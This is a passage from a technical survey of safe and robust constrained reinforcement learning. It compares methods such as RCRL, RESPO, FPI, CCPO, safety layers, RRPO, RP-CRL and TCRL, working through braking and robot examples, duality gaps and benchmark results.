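Yu and colleagues compared the learned set with the true set, computed by a numerical solver, on a system with two state variables, position and velocity. The two sets matched closely. On a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle while staying between two heights, RCRL reached zero violations and tracked the circle accurately wherever the limits allowed. A method with a hand-designed safety function also had no violations, but it was so conservative that the quadrotor only moved horizontally.

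RCRL also had the best constraint satisfaction on Safety Gym tasks with 76 or 112 observed variables, although no solver can compute the true feasible set for comparison on these tasks. The method explores the boundary of the feasible set, which causes additional violations early in training. Its convergence proof assumes finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics, and it shows convergence only to a local optimum.

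### Getting back to safety

Minimising only the worst violation does not reward a policy for recovering afterwards. Suppose a robot inside a hazard incurs a violation of 2, then 1, and can then either leave or stay and incur 1 at every step. The worst violation is 2 in both cases, so RCRL does not distinguish them. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection and minimises the discounted sum of violations instead. At γ = 0.99, the sum is about 3 if the robot leaves and 101 if it stays.

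The RESPO algorithm returns the agent to the feasible set whenever some policy can get there, provided the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. If the agent can either leave its current state through one step with a violation of 20 or stay and incur a violation of 1 at every step forever, staying gives the smaller discounted sum at γ = 0.9, where it totals 10. At γ = 0.99 staying totals 100, so the agent leaves.

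RESPO also allows random dynamics. Its feasibility function φ(s) is the probability that the policy ever violates the constraint from s:

φ(s) = max{ 1(s is unsafe), E[ φ(s′) ] }.

The objective weights the return by 1 − φ and the future cost by φ, where φ is computed for the safest policy. To make learning converge, the program multiplies the next value by a discount factor, so the learned function is not quite a probability. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain in 100 steps gets a value of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. The return therefore still has a weight of 0.63 in a state from which no policy can stay safe.

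In experiments on six tasks with up to 76 observed variables, RESPO generally earned the highest reward among the constrained methods while keeping violations low. RCRL earned slightly more on a task with moving obstacles, but with over three times the violations. Ablations showed that RESPO needed both its summed cost and its feasibility function. Replacing the summed cost with RCRL's objective produced very high costs. Using the summed cost with a single multiplier and a limit of zero, instead of the feasibility function, kept costs low but earned almost no reward.

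### Expanding the feasible region step by step

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid multipliers altogether. Their method, FPI, first computes the return and the feasible region of the current policy and then improves the policy differently on each side of the boundary. One function they use to represent the region is

F(s) = γᴺ,

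where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is zero if no violation ever occurs. Inside the region, the new policy maximises the return using only actions that keep the next state inside. Outside, it minimises F, which delays the first violation for as long as possible. If the policy can delay it forever, the state joins the region.

If the dynamics are deterministic and there are finitely many states and actions, the region never shrinks from one policy to the next, and the largest error in F is multiplied by at most γ at each iteration. The region can still be far from complete when this error is small, because discounting makes F close to zero in states where the first violation is many steps away.

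For continuous spaces, Yang and colleagues use neural networks and treat a state-action pair as feasible when the estimate is below 0.1. At γ = 0.99, this threshold would allow a violation 230 or more steps away even if the estimate were perfect, as would a discounted cost limit of 0.1. They justify the threshold for systems where an agent that can avoid violations for a finite time can avoid them forever.

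The table shows the percentage of feasible starting states from which each trained policy violated the constraint.

| Task | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | Hand-designed barrier | FPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 4.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Keeping in lane | 100 | 0 | 8.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 0 | 8.9 | 100 | 31.1 | 0 |

FPI is the only method that had no violations on any of the four tasks. The percentages are consistent with grids of about 15 to 24 starting states per task, so small unsafe regions could lie between the grid points. On four navigation tasks, FPI's cost was close to zero, though these tasks have no known feasible region to compare with.

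The three methods do not pursue the same goal once a violation is unavoidable:

| Method | Goal from an infeasible state | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| RCRL | Smallest worst violation | May never recover |
| RESPO | Smallest discounted sum of violations | Needs γ close to 1 to ensure recovery |
| FPI with F = γᴺ | Latest first violation | Ignores severity |

For the car 8 metres from the wall, all three lead to full braking. They differ if the agent can choose between a scratch in two seconds and a serious crash in three, where FPI leads it to choose the crash.

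### Updates that raise reward and reduce risk

The change in the policy that raises the return fastest often increases risk. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, look for an update that improves both. Their method measures risk with

F(s) = u(s) + γ·(1 − u(s))·E[ F(s′) ],

where u(s) is zero at safe states and rises towards 1 with the size of a violation. If u jumped straight to 1, F would equal FPI's γᴺ. The graded score lets the program distinguish a slight violation from a severe one.

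Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises the return fastest and k the direction that lowers the average of F over starting states fastest. They conflict if gᵀk < 0. The program then removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g⁺ = g − (gᵀk / kᵀk)·k and k⁺ = k − (gᵀk / gᵀg)·g.

The combinations of g⁺ and k⁺ with positive weights form a cone, and a small enough step along any of them improves both objectives. The method weights g⁺ by ‖k‖/(‖g‖ + ‖k‖) and k⁺ by ‖g‖/(‖g‖ + ‖k‖), so that neither dominates just because it is longer.

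Suppose g = (2, 0) and k = (−1, 1). Their sum, (1, 1), is perpendicular to k, so to first order it does not reduce risk. The projections g⁺ = (1, 1) and k⁺ = (0, 1) have weights 0.41 and 0.59, which gives the update (0.41, 1). Its inner product is 0.83 with g and 0.59 with k, so it raises the return and reduces the risk.

Hao and colleagues prove that an update of this kind achieves both if the step size is below 1/(2L), where L bounds how quickly either gradient changes. This limit does not depend on how strongly the two directions conflict. With a small enough step size, the policy also comes within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible risk after finitely many updates and stays there. It then reaches a point where no small change would raise the return noticeably without increasing the risk.

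The number of updates is finite but can be very large. With the largest step size and thresholds that the theorem allows, halving small tolerances for both risk and return multiplies the bound on the updates needed to reach low risk by about 64. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, exact gradients and a risk gradient that is zero only where the risk is lowest. In practice, the program estimates the gradients from sampled runs.

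More fundamentally, the guarantee applies only to the risk averaged over starting states, so an update can lower the average while making some previously safe starts unsafe. The function F describes individual states, but the update rule averages over them, as a CMDP does.

One test was a braking task with the same two state variables as the car, distance and speed. The learned boundary followed the true stopping limit over most of the state space, with larger errors where the agent had seldom explored. The policy stopped in time from all 15 starting states tested, with an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time, but its cost was 39% above the optimum. The other three methods failed from at least one start.

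Hao and colleagues compared their method, CCPO, with seven constrained alternatives on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including feasible region iteration (FRI), an earlier method that also uses γᴺ. Each entry gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, then the return.

| Robot | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FRI | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 50.2; 22.4 | 46.5; 19.3 | 4.8; 18.1 | 4.9; 23.7 |
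| Car | 46.9; 12.7 | 48.5; 25.8 | 6.6; 30.7 | 0.5; 28.6 |
| Four-legged | 4.8; 25.7 | 3.3; 21.9 | 8.3; 10.1 | 0.3; 25.1 |
| Racing car | 26.1; 17.7 | 17.6; 3.3 | 83.6; 25.9 | 4.5; 13.9 |

CCPO had few violations throughout but gave up some return on the last task. FRI's result on that task shows that learning a feasibility function is not enough to keep a policy feasible.

### Correcting an action before the agent takes it

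A program can also leave the policy unchanged and correct its actions as the agent runs. The program then has to enforce the constraint only at the agent's current state, rather than at infinitely many states. Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov projection works this way with a limit on expected future cost.

A *control barrier function* B(s) gives a condition for each action. B is at most zero on the states where the agent may be, and the next state must satisfy

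B(s′) ≤ (1 − β)·B(s), with 0 < β ≤ 1.

If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 too, so the agent never leaves the set. For the car, B = v²/10 − x works. At 10 metres per second, β = 1 lets the car coast until it is 11 metres from the wall, while β = 0.1 makes it start braking at 20 metres. A smaller β leaves more room for error. Inside the feasible set, some action always satisfies the condition, because full braking keeps B constant. Outside it, B is positive and would have to fall, which no pedal position can achieve.

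For most systems, nobody knows such a function exactly. Yang and colleagues designed barriers by hand for their comparison, and the one for the quadrotor led to violations from 31% of starting states.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn a simpler condition from data. Let c(s) be a measured quantity that must stay below a limit C, such as a temperature. A neural network g(s) predicts how an action changes it:

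c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

If the policy proposes an action μ that breaks the limit, the *safety layer* replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies c(s) + g(s)ᵀa ≤ C. The correction has the same form as Chow and colleagues' projection:

a = μ − λ·g(s), with λ = max( 0, c(s) + g(s)ᵀμ − C ) / g(s)ᵀg(s).

With several constraints, the program computes λ for each and applies the correction with the largest λ. This is correct if at most one constraint is active at a time. Near a corner, moving away from one wall may bring the agent closer to another.

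The correction also assumes that one step is enough to prevent a violation. A car at 10 metres per second would need a safety margin of 10 metres for this to work. The linear model predicts no change when a = 0, but a car with the pedal released still moves a metre closer in a tenth of a second. The formula also ignores the limits on the action, so it can give a pedal position above 1.

Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to physical systems where actions take effect quickly, and they tighten the limits to leave a margin. In the simplest of their four tasks, the agent directly sets the velocity of a ball that must stay between 0 and 1, and the safety layer starts correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. In the hardest task, the agent uses thrusters to steer a spaceship within a diamond-shaped area. The safety layer's network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

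Dalal and colleagues counted no violations in ten training runs on each task when the agent used the safety layer. Penalizing the agent for getting close to the walls did not prevent violations at any of the six margins they tried. In both spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting the walls and restarting. These results support the one-step assumption for an agent that moves slowly relative to its margin, but not for a fast car.

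### When the learned function is wrong

The guarantees above hold for the exact functions. In a continuous space, a program approximates these with a neural network, fitted by minimising the average squared error over sampled states, so an average again replaces a constraint at every state. Suppose the network for V_h is perfect on 99% of the samples and 2.5 metres too low on the rest. The root-mean-square error is 0.25 metres. But if the car at 8 metres and 10 metres per second is among that 1%, its estimated value is −0.5 instead of 2, and the agent treats a certain crash as avoidable.

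Such errors do more harm when the agent uses the estimates to choose actions. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0.5, so none is feasible, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates then averages −1.04, so an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate usually picks one that is wrongly estimated to be feasible.

If the estimate were off by at most e at every state, requiring it to be at most −e would restore the guarantee. But finding e requires the largest error over all states. A Lipschitz grid can bound that error in a few dimensions, but not for a robot with 76 observed variables. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names obtaining the largest feasible set as the main difficulty in solving RCRL's problem.

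When Dalal and colleagues kept the random action fixed throughout each training episode, their network predicted held-out data more accurately on average, but the safety layer performed worse. They conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the prediction error. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses a related problem in offline learning, where the agent cannot collect new data and the existing data contain few violations.

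### Projection, recovery and optimisation compared

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares projection, recovery and optimisation as ways to enforce constraints at each state. The safety layer is its example of projection. Its example of recovery is Recovery RL, which has one policy for the task and another that takes over when the predicted risk of the proposed action is too high. Optimisation methods build the constraint into training, using either a single multiplier or a multiplier network, as in FAC.

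The comparison also included USL, the paper's own method, which trains the policy with a fixed penalty on future cost and then corrects each proposed action with up to 20 gradient steps. All methods used the same base algorithm, TD3. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation after training, averaged over five runs.

| Task | TD3, no constraint | Safety layer | Recovery RL | Single multiplier | FAC | USL |
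|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Cartpole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 48.4 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Navigation | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Robot arm | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Driving | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety layer and Recovery RL are comparatively ineffective. They attribute this to linearisation errors and short-sighted corrections in the safety layer, and to errors in Recovery RL's risk estimate. Their results support the conclusion less clearly for Recovery RL, which had fewer violations than the single multiplier on two tasks and fewer than FAC on the robot arm. The quadrotor rates are also uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives rates about half as high for TD3 and USL.

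The test put the safety layer at a disadvantage because every task used a cost of 0 or 1, whereas Dalal and colleagues designed their linear model for smooth quantities such as distance. A cost that stays at 0 until a violation occurs does not indicate that one is near.

USL had the lowest violation rate on five of the six tasks, but its return on the navigation task was 6.4, compared with 9.7 for FAC and more than 12 for the others. USL needs both the penalty it uses in training and the corrections it makes to the policy's actions. On the speed limit task, violations occurred on 5.1% of steps with the penalty alone, 38.9% with corrections to an ordinary policy, and 0.6% with both. The corrections use gradient steps, which can repair a nearly safe action but often fail when the proposed action is far from any safe one. They make each decision take about five times as long, though the program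 can still make 400 decisions per second.

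## What happens when cost must stay within limits under the worst allowed dynamics?

The boundary v² ≤ 10x for the car on a wet road assumes that full braking slows it by exactly 5 metres per second squared. If braking may be as weak as 4, the car needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres instead of 10 to stop from 10 metres per second, and the feasible set shrinks to v² ≤ 8x. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 11 metres from the wall, stops 1 metre short of it if b = 5 but hits it at 3.5 metres per second if b = 4, so no policy can guarantee a cost of zero from that state.

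*Robust constrained reinforcement learning* limits the agent's cost and the transition model at the same time. For a model set 𝒫, the problem is

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P), subject to max over P in 𝒫 of C(π, P) ≤ d.

### Two worst cases for one policy

The worst model for the return may differ from the worst model for the cost. Suppose b lies between 4 and 6, and the car starts to brake 12.5 metres from the wall so that it stops in time even with the weakest brakes. If b = 6, it stops after 8.3 metres, 4.2 metres short of the wall. The weakest brakes therefore give the worst cost, and the strongest give the worst return. A policy that observes the car's speed can recover some of the lost distance by braking more gently.

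An algorithm that uses one adversary for both distance and cost can miss a violation. Suppose the car starts to brake at 11 metres. With b = 4, it covers 11 metres and crashes, at a cost of 1. With b = 6, it covers 8.3 metres and stops. If the adversary minimises the distance minus λ times the cost, it compares 11 − λ with 8.3. At λ = 2 it picks b = 6, so the score leaves out the crash. The correct score combines the distance from b = 6 with the cost from b = 4, which gives 8.3 − 2 = 6.3.

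If the model set is rectangular, robust Bellman equations give the worst-case return and the worst-case cost separately. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) proves that, in general, no such equation exists for the joint problem.

### Why the duality gap can be positive

In an ordinary CMDP, return and cost are both linear in the same visitation distribution, so the duality gap is zero. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warned that this argument may fail when the worst-case model depends on the policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives a two-state example with a nonzero duality gap.

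One can picture it as a robot with a workplace and a charger. The robot earns 1 for each step at work. At work it can stay or try to reach the charger, and an attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From the charger it always returns to work on the next step. With γ = 0.5, its discounted time at the charger must be at least 0.1. Frequent success is worst for the return and frequent failure is worst for charging. If the robot tries with probability q, the two worst-case values are

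return = 1/(0.5 + 0.1875q) and charging = 0.125q/(0.5 + 0.0625q).

| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case charging | Penalised score at λ = 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 2 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Try with q = 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| Always try | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The second policy is the best that meets the requirement. The smallest value of the dual function is 1.755, so the gap is 0.027. The paper's reported gap of 21/22 is for a required charging time of 1, which no policy can reach. Its formulas still give a positive gap for the requirement of 0.1 used here.

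No multiplier makes the second policy optimal. The robot's best policy is never to charge when λ is below 2.45, and to try to charge at every step when λ is above 2.45. A method that finds the best policy for each λ therefore switches abruptly between these two policies. The paper notes that some methods with multipliers could still converge to the best policy despite a positive gap.

The robot could reach a return of 1.755 by drawing one of the two extreme policies at the start of each run, with a 45% chance of "always try". In an ordinary CMDP, a policy that randomises at each step could achieve the same averages. Here, such a policy needs q = 0.37 to match the return but q = 0.42 to match the charging time, because the two values come from different models. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* restores a zero duality gap by allowing a draw at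 the start. The drawback is that the robot never charges in 55% of its runs. The same lack of convexity arises in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025), where the objective and constraints are long-run averages.

### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

The paper with the counterexample also proposes an algorithm without multipliers, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO). It keeps a target d₀ for the return and computes the worst-case value of the return and of each constraint separately. There are three cases:

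- If the policy misses a constraint by more than a tolerance δ, the program updates it to improve that constraint.
- If the policy meets the constraints but its return is more than δ below d₀, the program updates it to raise the return.
- If the policy meets both, the program sets d₀ to the current return and stores the policy if it is the best so far.

In the third case, the procedure as printed changes the target but not the policy. If the values were exact, it would therefore stop improving the policy as soon as the policy met every condition, so a working version has to set the target above the current return.

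The limit applies to expected cumulative cost, so it is an average, while the model set has a separate limit at each state-action pair. After T updates, the theorem bounds both the loss of return and the violation by terms of the form

K₁/√T + K₂·c,

where K₁ and K₂ are constants and c is the largest total variation distance between the predictions of any two allowed models. More training shrinks only the first term. An earlier version of the paper left out c, and a public review discussion exposed the error. For the car without noise, c = 1 as soon as the set contains two brake strengths, so the bound is of little use. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, accurate worst-case values, and a minimum probability of visiting every state.

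In a grid world, moves always succeeded in training but could slip in testing. RRPO learned a longer, safe path, while CRPO, a similar method that does not consider the worst case, learned the shortest, riskier one. In Mountain Car, a car must rock its way out of a valley and incurs a cost for each step above a speed limit. When the test raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO. On HalfCheetah with an energy limit, RRPO earned more reward than a robust method with a multiplier. A robust method without the constraint earned the most reward but exceeded the limit.

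### Replacing the multiplier with a switch

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, put the choice between objective and constraint into a single formula. They write the objective as a cost J₀ ≥ 0 to minimise, and solve

min over π of max{ J₀(π)/λ, C(π) − d },

with J₀ and C each taken under its own worst model. When C exceeds the limit by more than J₀/λ, an update lowers C. Otherwise it lowers J₀. If J₀ = 60 and λ = 2,000, the switch happens at an excess of 0.03, so the final policy can violate the limit by about that much. To remove the excess, Ganguly and colleagues tighten the limit by a margin ξ, which works if the best policy has at least that much slack.

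If ξ is known, the algorithm finds a policy that meets the limit and loses at most ε in the objective, using O(1/ε²) updates. If ξ is unknown, it needs O(1/ε⁴) updates and the policy may exceed the limit by up to ε. An earlier method had to repeat the optimisation in a binary search over the target for J₀, and took two to six times as long on four test problems. The guarantee covers finite spaces and assumes a routine that returns exact worst-case values.

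### An adversary in a continuous space

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, allow continuous states and actions. The next state is

s′ = f(s, a, ā) + ω,

where ā is the action of an adversary, such as another driver, and ω is noise. The model set thus contains all the dynamics that some adversary policy can produce. The constraint is again an average: the expected total of a safety score over an episode, J_u, must be at least b under the worst adversary. The agent maximises

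min over adversaries of { J_r − λ·max(b − J_u, 0) },

where J_r is the return. This formula has one adversary for both terms, but a large λ prevents the error in the braking example. With λ = 30, the policy that brakes at 11 metres scores 11 − 30 = −19 with weak brakes, so the adversary picks them and reveals the crash. For a policy that is safe under every model, the penalty is always zero and the adversary minimises the return alone.

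The RHC-UCRL algorithm learns a model of the unknown dynamics f from data, with bounds on the model's error. It chooses the agent's policy under the most favourable dynamics within those bounds, which encourages exploration, and then chooses the adversary's policy under the least favourable dynamics. It runs the two policies against each other for an episode.

The analysis assumes that f, the model's uncertainty, the rewards, the safety scores and both policies are Lipschitz. The noise must be independent from step to step, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The *regret* is the total loss of worst-case return over T episodes, compared with the best policy that meets the constraint. If λ grows like T^κ, with κ between 0 and ½, then, leaving aside factors for the episode length and the difficulty of learning f,

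regret grows like T^(½+κ) and total violation grows like T^(1−κ).

The published violation bound shows only a factor of √T because the larger term is in a separate factor, 1 + α. At κ = ¼, both totals grow like T^0.75, so cutting the average violation per episode to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many episodes.

Safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones in this total, which makes it stricter than many guarantees for CMDPs. However, it counts each violation under the adversary that the algorithm picked for that episode, and another adversary might cause a larger one. The bounds also contain a factor C^H for episodes of H steps. If f and both policies have a Lipschitz constant of 1, C is at least 3.46, so the factor is at least about 10²⁷⁰ for 500 steps.

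The experiments replace the exact optimisation with neural networks and gradient steps, so the theorem does not cover them. In the cartpole test, the agent also had only two actions, and a deterministic policy that switches between two actions is not Lipschitz. RHC-UCRL kept the cost in this test below its limit of 30, and its return approached the maximum of 500. On the pendulum, it also stayed within the limit but had a lower return than RH-UCRL, the comparison method. RH-UCRL has no constraint, so these tests do not show how RHC-UCRL compares with other constrained methods.

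### A limit on the peak cost

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the largest cost of a run. Their measure satisfies

V(s) = E[ (1 − γ)·c(s) + γ·max{ c(s), E[ V(s′) ] } ],

and must stay at or below b from every starting state under every allowed model. With deterministic dynamics and policies, and γ = 1, V is the true peak. With random transitions it can be lower than the expected peak, because it averages over the next states before taking the maximum. Suppose that the current cost is 0.5 and the next state costs 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. With γ = 1, V is 1, while the expected peak is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.5.

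A peak constraint can have a duality gap even when the model is known. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' example, one action gives a reward of 4 at no cost and ends the run. The other gives a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and lets the run continue. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.4 on V, the best policy that does not depend on the past stops with probability 0.2 at every step and has a return of 25.7, while the smallest value of the dual function is 64.8.

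An agent with memory can close this gap by stopping with probability 0.2 at the first step and otherwise continuing forever. Continuing does not raise the peak, because the cost stays at 0.5. The return is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 80 = 64.8, with the same expected peak of 0.4. Adding the largest cost so far to the state, as SCPO does, gives the agent this memory.

The algorithm, RP-CRL, uses the same switch as Ganguly and colleagues' 2025 method, with the peak in place of the total cost. Its model set has a separate limit at each state-action pair, measured by the largest difference in expected value over a chosen class of functions. If the value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, the worst case within a limit ρ only adds

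ρ·‖w‖

to each update target, where w contains the weights apart from the constant term. This avoids a search over models. But the addition is the same at every state, so for the return it hardly changes which actions look best. The program also varies gravity during training, and that gives the policy direct experience of different dynamics.

For rewards between −1 and 0, an exact solution exceeds the cost limit by at most 1/((1 − γ)β), where β is the weight that divides the objective. The cartpole experiment used β = 25 and a limit of 2, so at γ = 0.99 the bound would allow an excess of 4. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues leave a proof of convergence to future work.

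In the HalfCheetah experiment, the cost was the amount by which the largest joint torque exceeded 0.5, with a limit of 0.1. RP-CRL trained with random changes to gravity, drawn from a normal distribution with spread σ = 2.0, and the test used σ = 1.5. RP-CRL stayed within the limit and earned the highest return in the test, although it had earned less during training. The other methods had all trained at normal gravity, so the gain may come from the varied training alone.

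This experiment is also a weak test of safety under changed dynamics, because the cost depends only on the action. A controller that clips every torque to 0.6 meets the limit at any gravity. The cartpole test is more informative because its cost depends on the cart's position. There, σ rose from 0.5 in training to 2.0 in testing, and RP-CRL had a peak cost of zero. The same method trained at normal gravity also stayed below the limit, while a method with a multiplier did not.

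### Errors in what the agent observes

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, leave the dynamics unchanged and disturb the observations. For the car, a distance sensor that reads a metre too high has a similar effect to weak brakes: a policy that brakes at a reading of 10 metres starts when only 9 remain. The error pₜ can build up over time, subject to

‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε̄ₜ, with ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α·‖pₜ₋₁‖,

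and must stay within a fixed radius. If the first change can be 0.01 and α = 0.1, the largest errors in the first four steps are 0.010, 0.021, 0.034 and 0.051.

The limit is an average, the expected cumulative cost under the worst observation errors. To estimate it without training an attacker, TCRL finds the set Ω(s′) of actions that the policy might take if it misread the next state s′, and uses

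Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ·E[ max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ].

Xu and colleagues prove that this equation has a unique solution. The equation allows any error within the radius at each step, so it covers errors that build up gradually but also sudden jumps that the coupling rule forbids. The printed training target uses a minimum where it should use a maximum, so it would estimate the lowest cost instead of the highest.

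TCRL enforces the cost limit with a Lagrange multiplier. Two more constraints limit how strongly rewards correlate over time and how quickly their distribution changes, so that an attacker cannot easily predict the rewards. The main comparison was with ADV-PPOL, which trains against an attacker that maximises cost. Each entry gives the return, then the cost.

| Task | ADV-PPOL, correlated attack | TCRL, correlated attack | ADV-PPOL, maximum-cost attack | TCRL, maximum-cost attack |
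|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 522; 25.3 | 709; 3.8 | 724; 8.6 | 754; 15.6 |
| Ball, run | 962; 29.3 | 1,155; 1.6 | 1,155; 4.6 | 1,155; 6.6 |
| Car, circle | 116; 2.8 | 177; 2.4 | 114; 2.7 | 178; 7.6 |
| Car, run | 598; 0.4 | 900; 0.2 | 856; 0.4 | 862; 0.7 |

Each method had the lower cost against the kind of attack it was designed for. Without the worst-case cost estimate, TCRL's cost under the correlated attack rose from 1.6 to 27.6 on the ball's running task and from 0.2 to 20.5 on the car's.

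The correlated attack was probably far from the worst possible. It is designed to lower the return and raise the cost, with a weight below 1 on the cost. Yet TCRL's return was higher under attack than without it on all four tasks (for example, 900 instead of 760 on the car's running task), so leaving the observations unchanged would have done more harm by the attack's objective. The attack also relies on the kind of worst-case cost network that TCRL trains, so an attack built differently might expose weaknesses that this one misses.

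### How far the tests go beyond training

| Experiment | Disturbance in training | Disturbance in the test |
|---|---|---|
| RRPO, Mountain Car | Limited changes to the transitions at gravity 0.0025 | Gravity 0.003 |
| RHC-UCRL, both tasks | Adversary that shifts the state | Same kind of adversary |
| RP-CRL, cartpole | Gravity varies with σ = 0.5 | σ = 2.0 |
| RP-CRL, HalfCheetah | Gravity varies with σ = 2.0 | σ = 1.5 |
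| TCRL, all tasks | Any observation error within a radius | Attackers limited to a radius |

RP-CRL's cartpole test goes furthest beyond its training conditions, with gravity changes four times as large as those in training. Its HalfCheetah test is milder than training. Both tests draw gravity at random, so they measure typical performance over a range rather than the worst case that the constraint covers.

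Suppose the car's braking deceleration b can be as low as 4 m/s², but every test uses a b of at least 4.5. A policy that starts to brake 11.5 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second passes every test, because it needs at most 11.1 metres to stop. With b = 4, it hits the wall at 2.8 metres per second. The designer can avoid this by testing at b = 4, since weaker brakes always make a crash more likely. With 21 uncertain parameters, as in the HalfCheetah tests of WR²L, the designer has to search for the combination that gives the worst cost, and the search may stop too early.
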